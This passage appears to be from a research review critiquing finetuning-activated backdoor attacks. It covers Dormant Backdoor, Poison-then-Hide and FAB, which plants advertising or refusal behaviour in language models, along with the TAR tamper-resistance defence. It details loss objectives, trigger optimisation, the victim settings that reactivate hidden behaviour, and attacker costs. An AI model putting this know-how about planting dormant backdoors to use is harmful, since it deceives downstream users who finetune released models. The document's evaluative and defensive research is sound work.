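### Why does the trigger do nothing at release?

The stealth term compares the released model with the clean one only on clean pictures. Neither the formula nor the algorithm printed by Li and colleagues penalises a trigger that already works at release. A backdoor that responds to the trigger both before and after finetuning, and doesn't affect predictions on clean pictures, would score just as well on all three terms. So the objective doesn't explain why the ASR before finetuning is 0.13% and not 99%.

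Li and colleagues credit the stealth term with keeping the backdoor dormant at release, and they have some evidence for this. When they removed the term, the ASR at release on one half of Caltech101's classes rose from 0.28% to 99.21%. So unrolling alone probably doesn't keep the backdoor dormant. In the toy model with weights a and b, exact gradients kept the harmful score close to zero at release without a stealth term, but they evidently did not in CLIP.

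It is still odd that imitating a clean model on clean pictures switches off the trigger, because ordinary backdoors already behave normally on clean pictures. The large weight of 15 may hold the whole model so close to the clean CLIP that triggered pictures fall just short of the target class until finetuning moves them into it. Or the software may apply the stealth term to triggered pictures too, although the printed formula doesn't. That would make Dormant Backdoor more like the other attacks, since the advertising version of FAB includes advertising examples in its stealth data and Poison-then-Hide explicitly trains the released model not to respond to the trigger.

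The choice of target classes also poses a problem for Li and colleagues' explanation of how a backdoor could carry over between datasets. They argue that a concept such as "dog" has a similar internal representation in different datasets, so a backdoor could carry over from one set of dog pictures to another. But they use the first class of each dataset as the target, which is tench (a fish) in ImageNet and apple pie in Food101. Similar representations of the same concept can't turn a backdoor for tench into a backdoor for apple pie.

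CLIP offers a way around this because an attacker can give it any class name as text. The attacker could train one model with "apple pie" as the target and another with the first breed in OxfordPets. They would then need to know one of the victim's classes in advance, but not the victim's data. Li and colleagues don't explain how they matched the targets, so the table doesn't adequately support their claim that the task is completely unknown to the attacker.

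### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues designed their attack for victims who finetune every weight of an image encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into an internal representation. In the main example, the attacker starts with ResNet-50, a widely used network that has learned ImageNet's classes. They expect the victim to finetune it on aerial and satellite pictures, and they have some pictures from RESISC, a dataset of 45 kinds of scene. The target class is "parking lot". The attack has three stages:

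1. **Choose the trigger.** The attacker optimises a faint pattern against ten finetuned copies of the clean model. It may change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.
2. **Poison the model.** The attacker trains the model on ImageNet and RESISC at the same time, after replacing 5% of the RESISC examples with pictures that contain the trigger and have the label "parking lot".
3. **Hide the backdoor.** The attacker trains the model to stop responding to the trigger and then publishes it.

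The loss in the poisoning stage is

$$L_{\text{ImageNet}} + L_{\text{RESISC}} + \lambda_{\text{KD}}\,L_{\text{KD}} + \lambda_{\text{SP}}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

The first two terms are the classification errors on the two datasets. L_KD penalises differences between the model's outputs or internal representations on ImageNet pictures and those of a frozen clean model. The last term penalises any change from the starting weights θ₀. Together, the last two terms preserve the original model's useful capabilities.

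The hiding stage keeps these two terms and adds a third, L_sup:

$$\lambda_{\text{sup}}\,L_{\text{sup}} + \lambda_{\text{KD}}\,L_{\text{KD}} + \lambda_{\text{SP}}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

L_sup is high when the model gives the target class a high score on a picture with the trigger. Minimising it directly suppresses the backdoor on the pictures that would otherwise reveal it.

Jin and colleagues measured the model after each stage and again after the victim's finetuning. The victim used different RESISC pictures from the attacker's. The figures are averages over five runs:

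| Stage | Accuracy on RESISC | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoning | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| After hiding (the released model) | 2.1% | 0.01% |
| After the victim's finetuning | 92.9% | 87.1% |

The ASR varied across other models and datasets. When the attacker planted the backdoor in CLIP, the ASR on RESISC after finetuning was 60.4% (95% confidence interval ±15 percentage points). For ResNet-18, a smaller network, it was 54.1% on SVHN, a set of house number photographs. The highest ASR was 97.8%, for ResNet-50 on the tissue slides labelled "tumour" or "no tumour".

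Poison-then-Hide and Dormant Backdoor use simulated finetuning for different purposes, and they demand different things of the attacker:

| | Dormant Backdoor | Poison-then-Hide |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the simulated finetuning | Training the weights and the trigger | Choosing the trigger |
| Attacker's data | ImageNet | ImageNet and pictures for the victim's kind of task |
| What suppresses the trigger at release | Imitation of a clean model on clean pictures | Training on pictures with the trigger |
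| Victim's finetuning in the main test | LoRA, 16 pictures per class | All weights |

Jin and colleagues explain more convincingly than Dormant Backdoor how the backdoor stays hidden, but less convincingly why it comes back. Dormant Backdoor's attack loss directly rewards a released model whose backdoor will activate when the model is finetuned. Poison-then-Hide has no such reward, and Jin and colleagues say they haven't established what reactivates the backdoor.

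### A model that doesn't know the classes yet

The ASR of 0.01% at release may reflect the model's poor accuracy rather than a well-hidden backdoor. The released model scores only 2.1% on RESISC, about what random guessing among 45 classes would achieve, so it might almost never answer "parking lot", whether or not a picture contains the trigger.

The ASR can't be used to judge the backdoor until the victim has trained the new last layer for their own classes, because that layer's predictions are essentially arbitrary before then. An untrained layer often favours a few classes heavily, so the ASR will be high if the target happens to be one of them and close to zero otherwise.

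The other measurements before finetuning fit this explanation. On the tumour slides, the hidden ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 54.8%, not far from guessing, and an ASR of 57.6%, with a confidence interval of more than 21 points either way. These results don't establish that the attacker failed to hide the backdoor there, just as the RESISC results don't establish that they succeeded.

A tester could learn more by adding the trigger to ImageNet pictures, which the released model recognises, and comparing the model's outputs and internal representations with those of a clean encoder. This comparison wouldn't depend on an untrained layer.

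The attack success rate before finetuning should be more informative for Dormant Backdoor, since CLIP can recognise the victim's classes from their names alone. However, Li and colleagues report accuracy only after finetuning, so readers can't rule out that the released model assigns few pictures to the target class because it recognises the victim's classes badly.

### The flip rate

The usual attack success rate (ASR) also counts pictures that truly belong to the target class. Jin and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the flip rate, which counts only pictures from other classes whose predictions the trigger changes to the target.

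A simple formula connects the two measures. Suppose that a share π of the test pictures belongs to the target class, and that the model labels clean pictures correctly. If the trigger leaves the genuine target pictures where they are, and F is the flip rate, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx \pi + (1-\pi)F$$

In one test on SVHN, the finetuned model classified 15.8% of the pictures as the target digit without any trigger, and the flip rate was 45.2%. For these values, the formula gives an ASR of 53.9%, close to the 54.1% that Jin and colleagues measured.

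The main RESISC result barely changes, because with 45 equally common classes π is only 2.2%, so an ASR of 87.1% corresponds to a flip rate of about 86.8%. With two equally common classes, a trigger that does nothing still has an ASR of 50%. Jin and colleagues planted the backdoor in DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, and tested the finetuned model on tumour slides from a hospital that the victim's data did not include. The ASR was 71.5%, but the flip rate was 40.5%.

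The formula fails when the trigger also moves pictures that belong to the target class into other classes. In the same test, the hibernated backdoor had an ASR of 48.7%, which looks like no effect, but a flip rate of 13.9%. The trigger moved some pictures into the target class and at least as many out of it.

Li and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of all triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target, but they probably left out pictures of the target breed when they tested on OxfordPets. The dataset has 37 breeds, so a clean and perfectly accurate model would score about 2.7% by labelling the target breed correctly, and they report only 0.12% before finetuning. Leaving those pictures out would make little difference to the rates above 99% after finetuning.

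### How did earlier attacks do in the same tests?

Jin and colleagues also tested FAB, the hibernated backdoor, the latent backdoor and NeuBA. NeuBA is a persistent backdoor that ties a trigger to a fixed internal representation without choosing one of the victim's classes. These are a competitor's versions of the attacks, and Jin and colleagues don't describe how they adapted them. The results for ResNet-50 on RESISC were:

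| Attack | Accuracy before finetuning | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 2.1% | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| FAB | 2.8% | 97.3% | 22.4% |
| Hibernated backdoor | 68.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| NeuBA | 7.5% | 97.8% | 7.5% |
| Latent backdoor | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

After finetuning, all five models had accuracies between 92% and 94%, so none of the attacks stopped the victim from learning the task.

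NeuBA has no target class, so its figures, unlike the others, count any wrong answer to a picture with the trigger. Before finetuning, the rate was 97.8%, the same as random guessing among 45 classes would give. After finetuning, it was 7.5%, almost identical to the finetuned model's ordinary error rate of 7.4%. The trigger apparently had no effect before or after finetuning.

The latent backdoor's 2.3% is also about chance level. This was predictable, because the attack depends on frozen layers and the victim here trained all of them. The result is no new reason to prefer Poison-then-Hide when a victim freezes most layers.

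FAB's result is harder to interpret. Gloaguen and colleagues designed FAB for language models, where the planted behaviour was nearly absent before finetuning. In the image version, the ASR before finetuning was 97.3%. Either the adaptation lost the part of FAB that hides the behaviour, or the untrained last layer predicted "parking lot" for nearly every picture. The accuracy of 2.8% fits the second explanation, since a model that always gives one answer would be right about 2.2% of the time. The CLIP version of FAB on the tumour slides also fits it, with an ASR of exactly 100% and an accuracy of 50.5% before finetuning. The flip rate would distinguish the two explanations, but Jin and colleagues report only the ordinary ASR for these released models.

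The 22.4% rate after finetuning is weak evidence about how well simulated finetuning works on image models. FAB needed different settings for different language models, so someone who tuned it carefully for ResNet-50 might get a higher rate.

The hibernated backdoor had the fairest test of the four at release, because its model already recognised 68.1% of the RESISC pictures. Its ASR before finetuning was therefore meaningful, and it rose only slightly after finetuning, from 7.0% to 12.3%. Ning and colleagues had reported rates above 90% when the attacker's and victim's pictures came from the same dataset and the model had already learned that dataset's classes. In this test, the starting model came from ImageNet, and the victim trained a new last layer as well as the encoder.

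On other data, the earlier attacks did much better:

| Model and victim's data | Poison-then-Hide | FAB | Hibernated backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 54.1% | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, tumour slides | 97.8% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| CLIP, tumour slides | 73.3% | 59.9% | 53.1% |
| CLIP, RESISC | 60.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The differences in the first two rows are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. By the formula above, the rates for ResNet-50 on tumour slides correspond to flip rates of about 95%, so they aren't just an effect of having two classes. The RESISC results match Jin and colleagues' claim that existing attacks often fail when the victim finetunes the whole model, but in two of these settings FAB and the hibernated backdoor work as well as the new attack.

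Jin and colleagues didn't test Dormant Backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes BadBone, another attack on pretrained models, but neither comparison includes it. Any ranking of these attacks is a guess until someone runs them on the same models with the same data.

### Would the trigger fool a clean model?

A faint pattern can mislead a network that nobody has tampered with. Researchers call a pattern that does this for almost any picture a universal adversarial perturbation. It works because many tiny changes add up. If a class score were simply w·x, an attacker could raise it most by changing every input number by the maximum ε in the direction of its weight. The score would rise by

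$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Dormant Backdoor limits the change to each number to ε = 10/255, or about 0.04 if the numbers run from 0 to 1. In a linear classifier whose weights average 0.001 in size, changing every number by that amount in the direction that raises a score adds almost 6 to it, which is often enough to change the classifier's answer. Real networks aren't linear, but small changes add up in them too.

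Both attacks optimise their triggers against finetuned models, so the triggers might work on models that have no backdoor. The way to find out is to finetune a clean model on the victim's data, add the same trigger to the test pictures, and measure

$$\mathrm{ASR}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta_{\text{clean}}),\,\delta\big)$$

If the trigger worked almost as often on a clean finetuned model as on the attacked one, the attacker would have little need to publish a poisoned model. Li and colleagues report only the accuracy of the clean finetuned CLIP, not how often the trigger works on it, and Jin and colleagues don't report that rate for a clean model either. The flip rate can't replace it, because it compares the same model's answers with and without the trigger.

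A low ASR before finetuning suggests that the trigger isn't a perturbation that fools every version of CLIP, since that would also fool the released model, but it could still be one that fools only finetuned models. The first stage of Poison-then-Hide searches for such a pattern, one that works on clean models after finetuning but not before. Dormant Backdoor's trigger could have acquired the same property during its training.

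The theory in Poison-then-Hide makes this question more pressing. Jin and colleagues prove that the trigger will work on the victim's finetuned model if

$$\kappa > \sqrt{2}\,C\left[(1+\eta L)^T d_0 + \frac{\rho}{L}\Big((1+\eta L)^T - 1\Big)\right]$$

Here κ is the margin by which a simulated finetuned copy scores the target class above the others on a triggered image, and d₀ is the distance between the victim's starting weights and the copy's. The mismatch between the victim's gradients and the simulated ones is at most ρ. T is the number of steps, η is the learning rate, L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes, and C is an upper bound on how much the outputs change with the weights.

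The simulated copies started from the clean model, while poisoning and hiding moved the released model away from it. A victim who starts from the clean model therefore has a smaller d₀ and meets the condition more easily. Taken at face value, the theorem gives more support to the claim that the trigger works on clean finetuned models than to the claim that the planted backdoor works. In practice, it probably guarantees neither, because with ηL = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the factor (1 + ηL)^T is about 21,000, so κ would have to be enormous.

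The experiments give better reasons to think that planting the backdoor matters. In one, the victim's data included all 919 pictures that the attacker had poisoned, but without the trigger and with their correct labels. The ASR after finetuning fell from 99.7% to 0.0%, while accuracy dropped by only about two points. A perturbation that fools any finetuned model should still have worked after this finetuning.

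To test a defence, Jin and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 containing the hidden backdoor to imitate a clean encoder, then finetuned it on clean RESISC pictures. The ASR was 19.9%, compared with 87.1% without the defence. This test is fairly close to the missing control, and suggests that the trigger alone causes only a small part of the effect. Dormant Backdoor reports no comparable test, so its ASRs above 99% could still come more from the trigger than from the planted weights.

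## How far does activation depend on the way the victim finetunes?

In the main experiments on FAB, the attack on language models, every victim finetuned in the same way. They trained all the weights for 2,000 steps with the AdamW optimiser, lowering the learning rate steadily from 5×10⁻⁵ to zero. These settings are close to the defaults in Hugging Face's training software. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B with other settings, changing one at a time and repeating each run five times. Every change lowered the attack success rate (ASR), often to almost zero. Dormant Backdoor, the attack on CLIP, kept working under every setting that Li and colleagues tried.

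### FAB under other settings

The table shows the average ASR after finetuning. Before finetuning, the released model mentioned the brand in about 0.3% of its answers.

| Victim's settings | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate 1×10⁻⁴ | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
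| Learning rate 1×10⁻⁵ | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Learning rate 5×10⁻⁶ | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Adafactor (another optimiser) | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| SGD (plain gradient descent on small batches) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Cosine schedule with warm-up | 17.4% | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| Linear schedule with warm-up | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |

A schedule changes the learning rate during training. With warm-up, it starts near zero and rises over the first steps before it falls again.

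Gloaguen and colleagues say FAB shows "strong robustness" to these choices, naming the number of steps, LoRA, the learning rate and the schedule. Their results support this fairly well for the number of steps, since training five times as long left most of the effect in place on two of the three datasets, but not for the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate or dividing it by five removes nearly all of the advertising. With LoRA, the advertising rate on PubMedQA falls to a fifth of its default value, and on CodeAlpaca it is no higher than before finetuning. Of the 27 advertising rates measured with a changed setting, only six exceed 10%, and 11 are below 2%.

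The advertising seems to depend on both how far the weights move in total and how large the individual steps are. If it appears only when the weights move far enough, that would explain the low rates at small learning rates, but not the results of the longest run and the doubled learning rate. When a learning rate η falls evenly to zero over T steps, the learning rates add up to ηT/2. This sum is 0.05 at the default settings, 0.10 with the doubled learning rate and 0.25 over 10,000 steps. The longest run could therefore move the weights furthest, yet it kept a rate of 31.1% on PubMedQA, while the doubled learning rate left 0.6%.

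The two schedules with warm-up gave similar results on all three datasets, so the warm-up probably weakens the attack more than the shape of the later decline does. Without warm-up, AdamW's first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. FAB's simulated finetuning also uses AdamW, and the released model may have adapted to this kind of sudden start, though nobody has tested this.

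The result for SGD probably says little about the attack. In a model with a billion weights, AdamW's first step covers a distance of about

$$5\times10^{-5}\times\sqrt{10^9}\approx 1.6$$

Each SGD step moves the weights by the learning rate times the length of the gradient. If that length is 1, 2,000 steps move them by at most 0.05 in total. Gloaguen and colleagues don't mention raising the learning rate for SGD. If they kept it at 5×10⁻⁵, the model had hardly changed when they tested it, and a victim who wanted to learn anything from the data would have picked a higher rate.

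The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the LoRA result. People who use LoRA often choose higher learning rates than people who train all the weights, and Li and colleagues' default for LoRA on CLIP is four times FAB's default. A victim who used LoRA with a better-suited learning rate might see more advertising than the table shows.

The results also vary more than the five repetitions show. At the default settings, the standard deviation was only 3.8 percentage points on PubMedQA and 2.7 on the maths problems. But elsewhere in the same paper, experiments with apparently identical settings gave 48.3%, 40.1% and 53.3% on PubMedQA, and up to 42.0% on the maths problems. This extra variation most likely comes from the attacker's own training, which can turn out better or worse from one run to the next.

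All of these tests used the advertising attack on one small model. The attack on safeguards may well be less sensitive to the victim's settings, since it worked even after finetuning on Alpaca, but Gloaguen and colleagues didn't vary those settings for it. Lee and colleagues kept the original settings when they attacked larger chat models, so their high rates don't show whether activation would survive different ones.

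### Distillation and preference training

Victims don't always train on correct answers. In logit distillation, they train the model to match another model's probabilities for every possible next token. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, so that it favours the better one. FAB simulates neither, but both activated the advertisement to some extent:

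| Training method | Data | ASR after training | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distillation | PubMedQA | 8.9% | 0.7 |
| Logit distillation | CodeAlpaca | 6.7% | 2.3 |
| Logit distillation | OpenMathInstruct | 17.0% | 14.7 |
| DPO | UltraFeedback | 12.0% | 6.2 |

With distillation on maths problems, the standard deviation is nearly as large as the average, so some victims would get a model that produces many advertisements and others would get one that produces hardly any.

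The DPO result is more interesting than its size suggests. UltraFeedback consists largely of general prompts, as Alpaca does, and ordinary finetuning on Alpaca didn't activate the advertisement at all. The form of the DPO loss offers a possible explanation. For a prompt with a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

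where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, p_ref comes from a fixed reference model, and β sets how strongly the model may depart from it. Suppose the model advertises in a share p of its answers to this prompt, and neither answer in the pair contains an advertisement. The advertising then multiplies the probability of both answers by 1 − p. Ordinary finetuning would push p down for this reason, but in DPO the two terms log(1 − p) cancel, so the loss exerts no direct pressure against the advertisement. A victim who follows ordinary finetuning with DPO could still have removed the behaviour in the first stage.

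### Why does Dormant Backdoor hold up better?

Li and colleagues ran a similar series of tests on the attacked CLIP, again changing one setting at a time:

| Victim's choice | ASR after finetuning |
|---|---|
| What to train | LoRA 99.5%, normalisation layers only 99.0%, all weights 96.5%, bias terms only 95.9%, prompt only 94.1% |
| Optimiser | SGD 100.0%, AdamW 99.5%, Adam 99.4% |
| Learning rate | 2×10⁻³: 95.7%, 2×10⁻⁴: 99.5%, 2×10⁻⁵: 99.2% |
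| Schedule | Stepwise 99.9%, constant 99.6%, cosine 99.5% |
| Passes through the data | 20: 99.5%, 50: 99.1% |

Varying the learning rate over a hundredfold range makes almost no difference here, while a factor of two was enough to disable FAB's advertisement. But these tests were easier for the attacker, who apparently had proxy data from the victim's own dataset and didn't have to rely on ImageNet. The default result matches, in both accuracy and ASR, an earlier experiment in which the attacker used half of the classes in Caltech101 and the victim used the other half.

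Part of the gap may come from the difference between classifying pictures and writing text. A classifier picks the class with the highest score. If the trigger puts the target class five points ahead, a finetuning setting that lowers its score by two points changes no predictions, and the ASR stays at 100%. In a language model, the same drop makes the brand name less likely at each point in the answer, so the share of answers that contain it can fall gradually.

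The input trigger probably also protects Dormant Backdoor from the victim's own data, as the keyword seems to have done in one version of FAB. Testing that version with LoRA and several learning rates would show how much of the difference is due to a trigger, but Gloaguen and colleagues tested it only with the default settings.

CLIP's victims also trained on very little data, roughly 800 pictures (16 for each of about 50 classes), whereas FAB's victims saw 64,000 examples. A small dataset gives finetuning less material to overwrite a backdoor with. But a small dataset can't be essential for every attack on image models. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests of Poison-then-Hide, the victim finetuned on about 600,000 pictures of house numbers and the attacker had only 3,000 pictures. The ASR was 55.3%, about the same as when the attacker had ten times as many pictures.

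The missing control on a clean finetuned CLIP also makes this result harder to interpret. If the trigger worked on that model too, the attack would hardly depend on the planted weights, so it would be unsurprising that the victim's settings made little difference.

### What must the attacker know about the victim's data?

Li and colleagues claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's task, while Jin and colleagues' attacker has to anticipate it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Li and colleagues' five test datasets all contain photographs of things such as flowers, pets and food, and ImageNet contains many similar photographs. They did not test victims who worked with X-rays, satellite pictures or handwriting.

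Jin and colleagues did test larger changes in the data, and report both the ASR and the stricter flip rate:

| Attacker's data | Victim finetunes on | Test pictures | Model | ASR | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides | Slides from three hospitals | Slides from a fourth hospital | ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 71.8% |
| RESISC | UC Merced | UC Merced | ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| RESISC | UC Merced | UC Merced | CLIP | 61.0% | 48.9% |
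| RESISC | UC Merced | UC Merced | DINOv2 | 55.8% | 39.7% |
| SVHN | SVHN | SVHN | ResNet-18 | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| SVHN | SVHN | MNIST | ResNet-18 | 11.6% | 1.1% |
| SVHN | MNIST | MNIST | ResNet-18 | 10.4% | 0.04% |

The hospital test mainly changes the images the finetuned model is tested on, because the attacker's and the victim's training slides come from the same collection. It shows that a backdoor can still activate on slides from a hospital whose data neither the attacker nor the victim used, though at a somewhat lower rate.

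The remote-sensing test is closer to a real attack. UC Merced is another set of aerial pictures, with 21 classes, and it shares the target class "parking lot" with RESISC. On three measures of distance between internal representations, the two datasets are about three to eleven times as far apart as two random halves of RESISC. The backdoor in ResNet-50 worked as well as it had on RESISC. The result for CLIP was much less certain, with the confidence interval for the ASR extending almost 20 percentage points either way.

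Adding enough noise to the UC Merced images stopped the attack from working. Moderate noise lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 84.2% and the attack success rate from 93.9% to 78.2%. With four times as much noise, accuracy was 50.8% and the attack success rate was 4.0%, about chance level.

The attack failed almost completely on MNIST, although the victim's task was again to recognise the ten digits. SVHN contains colour photographs of house numbers, while MNIST contains white handwritten digits on a black background. After finetuning on MNIST, the model recognised 99.4% of the digits, but the trigger changed only 0.04% of predictions to the target. The ASR of 10.4% is just the share of pictures that the model would have assigned to the target digit without the trigger.

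This result doesn't show that finetuning on MNIST leaves the backdoor dormant. The row above it in the table is for a model finetuned on SVHN, where the backdoor works on house numbers, yet the trigger had almost no effect on handwritten digits in that model either. The trigger seems unsuited to such pictures. Jin and colleagues don't report testing the MNIST-finetuned model on house numbers with the trigger, which they would need to do to find out whether MNIST finetuning reactivates the backdoor. Whether the backdoor is dormant or the trigger is unsuited to the pictures makes no difference to a victim who only works with handwriting, but the second explanation means that the attacker has to know what the pictures look like as well as which classes they show.

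Too close a match can also ruin the attack. The backdoor disappears when the victim trains on correctly labelled copies of all the pictures that the attacker poisoned, and Jin and colleagues tested smaller overlaps as well:

| Share of the poisoned pictures in the victim's data | ASR after finetuning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.7% |
| 25% | 46.7% |
| 50% | 49.7% |
| 75% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 0.0% |

At 25% and 50%, the results varied so much between runs that the confidence intervals extend from about zero to above 95%. An attacker who takes pictures from a popular public dataset therefore runs a risk, because the victim may train on the same ones. FAB has a related weakness. Its advertisement appeared least often when the victim used the attacker's own proxy dataset. Ideally, the attacker's data would resemble the victim's without overlapping.

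Poison-then-Hide has been tested with LoRA only once. The victim trained 2.5% of the weights in ResNet-18 on SVHN, and the ASR was 55.0%, almost the same as with full finetuning. Jin and colleagues rightly warn against generalising from a single run, but this one did not show the sharp drop that LoRA caused for FAB.

### Defenders who use the same objective

Some developers face the attacker's problem from the other side. When they publish a model's weights, anyone can finetune away its refusals, and the developers want to prevent that. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train a model for this purpose with a method called TAR. Its objective is

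$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[L_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights after simulated finetuning on harmful data, and L_TR is low when the model is still safe after that finetuning. L_retain keeps the released model useful. TAR has the same two-level structure as a finetuning-activated attack, with safety in place of the planted behaviour, and uses the same first-order approximation. Unlike FAB, TAR averages over different simulated finetuning runs.

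TAR's development showed that an outer loop can satisfy its objective without solving the problem. At first, the outer loop rewarded a large error on the harmful data. The model's error rose sharply in the first few simulated steps, but further finetuning soon brought it down to a low level. TAR got better results by rewarding uncertain predictions, which eventually held back finetuning throughout the simulated run. An attack trained on one short simulation might likewise depend on details of that simulation, and FAB's sensitivity to the learning rate would fit this.

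Tamirisa and colleagues tested the safeguards against up to 26 finetuning adversaries with different learning rates, schedules, optimisers and batch sizes. They report that the adversaries could not remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps. They also say they added some of the adversaries after finding attacks that broke intermediate versions of the method. That is good practice, but it means they developed the final version knowing some of the attacks it would be tested against.

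Later tests were less favourable. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined several supposedly durable safeguards and concluded that an evaluation can easily make them look more durable than they are. They advised researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threats. Gloaguen and colleagues cite this work as finding that two-level defences are brittle when the finetuning varies, and their own tests of FAB largely follow its design. TAR's record also suggests that simulating a wider range of victims might not make FAB reliable.

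*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that resistance to harmful finetuning is an incomplete test of these safeguards, because people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

### Does the attacker need only some victims?

Gloaguen and colleagues accept that two-level defences are brittle but argue that brittleness matters less for an attack. A defence fails if an adversary finds one way around it, whereas an attack is a serious threat as long as a "non-negligible number" of finetuning attempts activate it.

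The argument is sound as far as it goes. Suppose that each finetuning recipe has a 20% chance of breaking a safeguard. If the chances are independent, an adversary who tries ten recipes succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-0.2)^{10}\approx 89\%$$

The adversary searches for finetuning settings and keeps the one model that worked. Victims of a planted backdoor don't search, because they don't know there is a backdoor to defeat. If 1,000 people finetune the model and the backdoor activates for 5% of them, the attacker has 50 compromised models.

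The attacker has a second advantage, which Gloaguen and colleagues don't mention. Someone who removes a safeguard trains directly against it. If the defender wants the loss on harmful data to stay high, the defender's loss is roughly −L_F, where L_F is the loss the adversary minimises. The inner product of the two gradients is then −‖∇L_F‖², which is negative, so every small finetuning step weakens the safeguard. By contrast, finetuning on maths problems doesn't inherently train the model against a planted advertisement. When the victim's data do train against the planted behaviour, as Alpaca does with the advertisement, FAB also fails.

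The number of victims for whom the backdoor activates depends on how people finetune, and nobody has measured that for these attacks. Suppose 80% of victims use LoRA and 20% use the default settings. From the rates in the first table, the finetuned models would on average advertise in about 16% of their answers if everyone trained on PubMedQA, but in less than 3% if everyone trained on CodeAlpaca. A rate of 3% could satisfy an advertiser whose brand appears in thousands of conversations, but it would do little for an attacker who wants to make a model useless by having it refuse harmless requests.

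Having more victims also makes the attack more likely to be reported, and a single report to the model hub can end it for everyone who hasn't yet downloaded the model. If each of the 50 compromised users has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is about 92%. An input trigger reduces this risk.

The argument doesn't help an attacker targeting a particular victim, such as one company or hospital. That attacker gets a single attempt, and the victim chooses the finetuning settings. If the victim finetunes with LoRA on programming exercises, FAB's advertisement almost never appears.

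## What does the attack cost, and which design choices decide its success?

The attacker has to simulate finetuning on a fresh copy of the model before each change to the released weights, so the attack takes more compute than ordinary finetuning. Even so, Gloaguen and colleagues needed an average of only three and a half hours on one graphics processor to attack a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Success depends more on how the attacker uses that time, since FAB fails almost completely when the simulated finetuning is too short.

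### Counting the steps

With T outer steps and k simulated steps in each, the attacker takes about T × k gradient steps. FAB's standard settings give

$$2{,}000 \times 50 = 100{,}000$$

simulated steps, each on a single example. The victim takes 2,000 steps with 32 examples each, or 64,000 examples in total. FAB's outer loop also uses 16 examples for each of its three loss terms, which adds 96,000 over the whole run. The attacker therefore processes about three times as many examples as the victim but takes about 50 times as many steps.

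The ratio of running times lies between these two ratios. Finetuning the 1B model on one dataset took the victim 20 minutes on the same kind of processor (an Nvidia H100 or GH200), so the attack took about ten times as long. Steps with one example are inefficient because the processor must read and update a billion weights however few examples it handles. By these figures, each of the victim's steps took 0.6 seconds for 32 examples, while each of the attacker's simulated steps took up to 0.13 seconds for one.

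The attack takes more compute when the first attempt isn't good enough. The advertising attack on Phi-2 needed a second round of training, for a total of 6,000 outer steps and 300,000 simulated steps. Comparing four weights for the stealth term on Phi-2 required training 20 attacked models, five for each weight. Phi-2 and the 3B Llama also needed four GH200 processors instead of one.

Poison-then-Hide, the attack on image encoders, simulates finetuning only once, at the beginning. Jin and colleagues report that a complete run takes between 30 minutes and 6 hours on one RTX A6000 workstation GPU. It is unknown how much compute Dormant Backdoor needs, because Li and colleagues don't report the number of simulated steps, the hardware or the running time.

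### Why exact gradients need so much memory

Exact unrolling works backwards through the simulated finetuning, and at every step it needs the weights from that moment. For 50 steps on a model with a billion weights, at 2 bytes per weight, that means storing

$$50 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 100\ \text{GB}$$

Even without the activations, this is more than the 80 or 98 GB of memory on the processors that Gloaguen and colleagues used. AdamW also keeps two running averages for each weight, and the attacker would need their history too.

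The attacker can save memory by checkpointing, which means storing the weights only at every seventh step and recomputing the steps in between when the backward pass reaches them. This requires at most 14 copies of the weights, or 28 GB, at once. The gradient stays exact if the repeated steps use the same examples and random numbers, but the attacker has to repeat about 42 of the 50 steps. The backward pass also needs a product with second derivatives at every step, which typically takes about as much compute as two ordinary gradients. Each outer step would therefore take as much compute as roughly 190 gradients instead of 50.

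The first-order approximation, which FAB uses, avoids both problems. The attacker keeps only the released weights and the current copy, about 4 GB plus the optimiser's averages, however long the simulation runs. But the approximation discards information about which of the attacker's changes the victim's training will overwrite. Gloaguen and colleagues don't report a comparison with exact gradients, so it isn't clear how much the approximation weakens the attack.

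A shorter simulation would also save memory. Exact unrolling through five steps needs only 10 GB for the stored weights, but FAB barely works with so few steps.

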